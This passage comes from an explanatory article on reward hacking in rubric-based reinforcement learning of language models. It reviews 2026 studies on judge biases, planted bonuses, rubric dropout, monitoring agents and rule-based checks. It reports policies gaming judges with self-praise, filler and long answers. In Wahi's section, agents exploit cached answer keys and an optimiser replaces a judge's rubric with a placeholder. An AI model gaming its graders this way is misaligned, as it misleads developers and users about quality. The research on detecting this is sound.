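GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first type. Stricter instructions may not, because the judges' prompt already included an instruction to give credit only if a response met every part of a criterion.

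### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models as a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy writes ten responses per prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

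gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means the policy has become more likely to write the way it does with the rubric even when it can't see the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop early. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score peaked.

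The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't, so much of what it had to learn in training was which points the graders rewarded, rather than how to write them. The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because it only compares the policy with a version of itself that follows that rubric.

### When the rubric leaves things out

The rubrics had a serious gap. The three panel judges compared the original model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. These percentages are from the paper's text; its table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, gives 86% and 82%.

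Without the rubrics, the judges also scored each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and under 9% went to correctness and things to avoid. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs more completely than the ways it might mislead someone. During training, responses went from including 27.6% of the wanted content to 42.5%, and from 25.6% of the wanted disclaimers to 60.4%. Success on correctness and avoidance fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

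The judges without rubrics may be biased too, because their prompt was also a written standard, and it penalized long answers. It named the five qualities in the table, scored factual correctness by the number of errors, and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Responses that met more of the criteria for wanted content tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who wants a thorough answer might accept the additional false claims.

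The same three models reversed their preference when their instructions changed, which shows that the two standards conflict but not which one is right. No people compared the responses. If the second standard undervalues thoroughness, overall quality fell less than the table suggests, and for some readers it may not have fallen at all. But the average response did grow from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, a measurement that doesn't depend on any judge. A developer who wanted short, accurate answers would not have got them from this training, even with a good judge.

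The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns correctness and things to avoid. Judges without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of these prompts, excluding ties. The researchers tested the same trained model rather than training a new one on HealthBench's criteria, so this result doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would fix the problem. Adding penalties and training again would be a better test.

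### Planting a bias and finding it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding a known bias. One judge scored each response normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

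Reward hacking began between step 68, for blessing phrases in medical answers, and step 478, for self-praise on instruction-following tasks. It began sooner when the trick already tended to occur in good responses, because training reinforced the two together. After that, the trick spread more slowly if the model had difficulty producing it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

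The self-praise bonus did the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after normal training and 36.1 after training with the bonus. But the damage did not show on Arena-Hard, a general test with an LLM judge, where a model trained with the bonus on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3.

Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for hacking. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a possible hack, counts how often it occurs and estimates when it began. The best version's estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a stylistic habit looks harmless unless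 it is compared with earlier responses.

All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single strong bias, while real judges have several weaker ones. The agent can identify which checkpoint a developer should go back to, but it doesn't repair the judge or the rubric.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the responses to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. This takes one extra line of code and no extra judge calls.

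In the earlier example, the vague sentence would earn nothing whenever dropout removed the second criterion, but it would still earn credit at other times, so the incentive to write it would remain. Yang and colleagues show that dropout shrinks every response's average advantage by the same factor, before advantages are divided by the standard deviation. It also adds noise, mostly for responses that owe their lead to a single criterion. They suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks, but they regard the explanation as intuition, not an established mechanism.

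They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, grade the models' responses to separate test prompts. The late averages below cover steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size and field | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Late average, 30% dropout | Late average, 50% dropout |
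|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing because they appear at every model size and both dropout rates. The gains in medicine are less convincing. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. The table shows the run that averaged 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout. Nearly all the other settings had a single run, so a difference of two or three points could be luck.

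In every row, the best score without dropout is higher than either late average with dropout. Stopping at the right moment would therefore have helped more than dropout, although picking the best checkpoint afterwards slightly overstates the benefit of stopping. Dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If each of two copies has an independent 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains 75% of the time and keeps rewarding the trick. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. It raised the late averages by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from comparing the second run of each method on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the first runs, block dropout was 1.1 points worse.

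Neither version of dropout adds a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to fixes applied during training and proposes repairing the rubric beforehand.

### Checks that don't depend on a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompt, without changing the model's weights. One LLM proposes changes, and the system keeps those that raise the score. Reward hacking occurs here too, because the system also keeps changes that raise the score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

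In one case, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms that a judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. In another, agents found cached answer keys and scored 100% on a contract test, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. In a third, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a 3 for every rating. These ratings happened to match the reference scores slightly better than the judge's had.

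To fix this, Wahi lets simple rules overrule the LLM reviewer. A program rejects changes that add too many examples, tell the agent to read files, or break the output format. The agents under test work without file access, and the system undoes any change that lowers the pass rate. Each test can also include a "canary", a case that no agent can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign that the agent cheated.

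Over about 50 rounds, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had been approved by the LLM reviewer but made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total somewhat overstates what the checks achieved, because two of the rejections enforced a limit that the optimiser had never been told about, and another was the placeholder incident, which the paper says elsewhere was caught only by a human audit. The results come from one family of models, mostly on tests with fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

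Fixed rules can check things a program can recognise, but not whether a legal explanation is sound, and some of the pass rates still come from an LLM judge. A rule can make that judge's work easier to check. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that gained credit by claiming to be correct. Their rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone. The paper's fix requires the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion, and then checks the quoted lines. This should catch credit for something the response never said, but a judge could still quote a real sentence that only mentions the right topic.

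### Signs to watch during training

The training score is the least useful sign, because it rises whether the policy is improving or cheating. Several others are cheap enough to check regularly:

| Warning sign | How it appeared in the experiments | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge's score falls while the training judge's rises | For Yang and colleagues' largest medical model, the fall began around step 240 | Both judges may share a bias or use the same incomplete rubric |
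| Responses grow much longer | They became 4.1 times as long in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, and 2.8 times with the strong one | Some prompts need longer answers |
| Responses to different prompts look alike | Late in Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, they filled up with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all hit the length limit | A consistent layout can be useful |
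| High-scoring responses praise themselves | Wang and colleagues saw this begin after more than 450 steps | A policy may use a trick that nobody thought to look for |
| Every response to a prompt gets full marks | *OPD Before RL* found this often in its original scores | The prompt may simply be easy |

Checking for these signs before training gives the developer a baseline, and saving checkpoints lets them return to an earlier version of the model. Reading the highest-scoring responses from early and late in training side by side also helps, because those responses are the most likely to have received undeserved credit.

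People who haven't seen the rubric should compare responses from the current policy and the original model, without knowing which model wrote which response, to reveal what the rubric leaves out. Agreement between the training judge and a stronger judge can't replace this test, because both may be correctly applying the same incomplete rubric.
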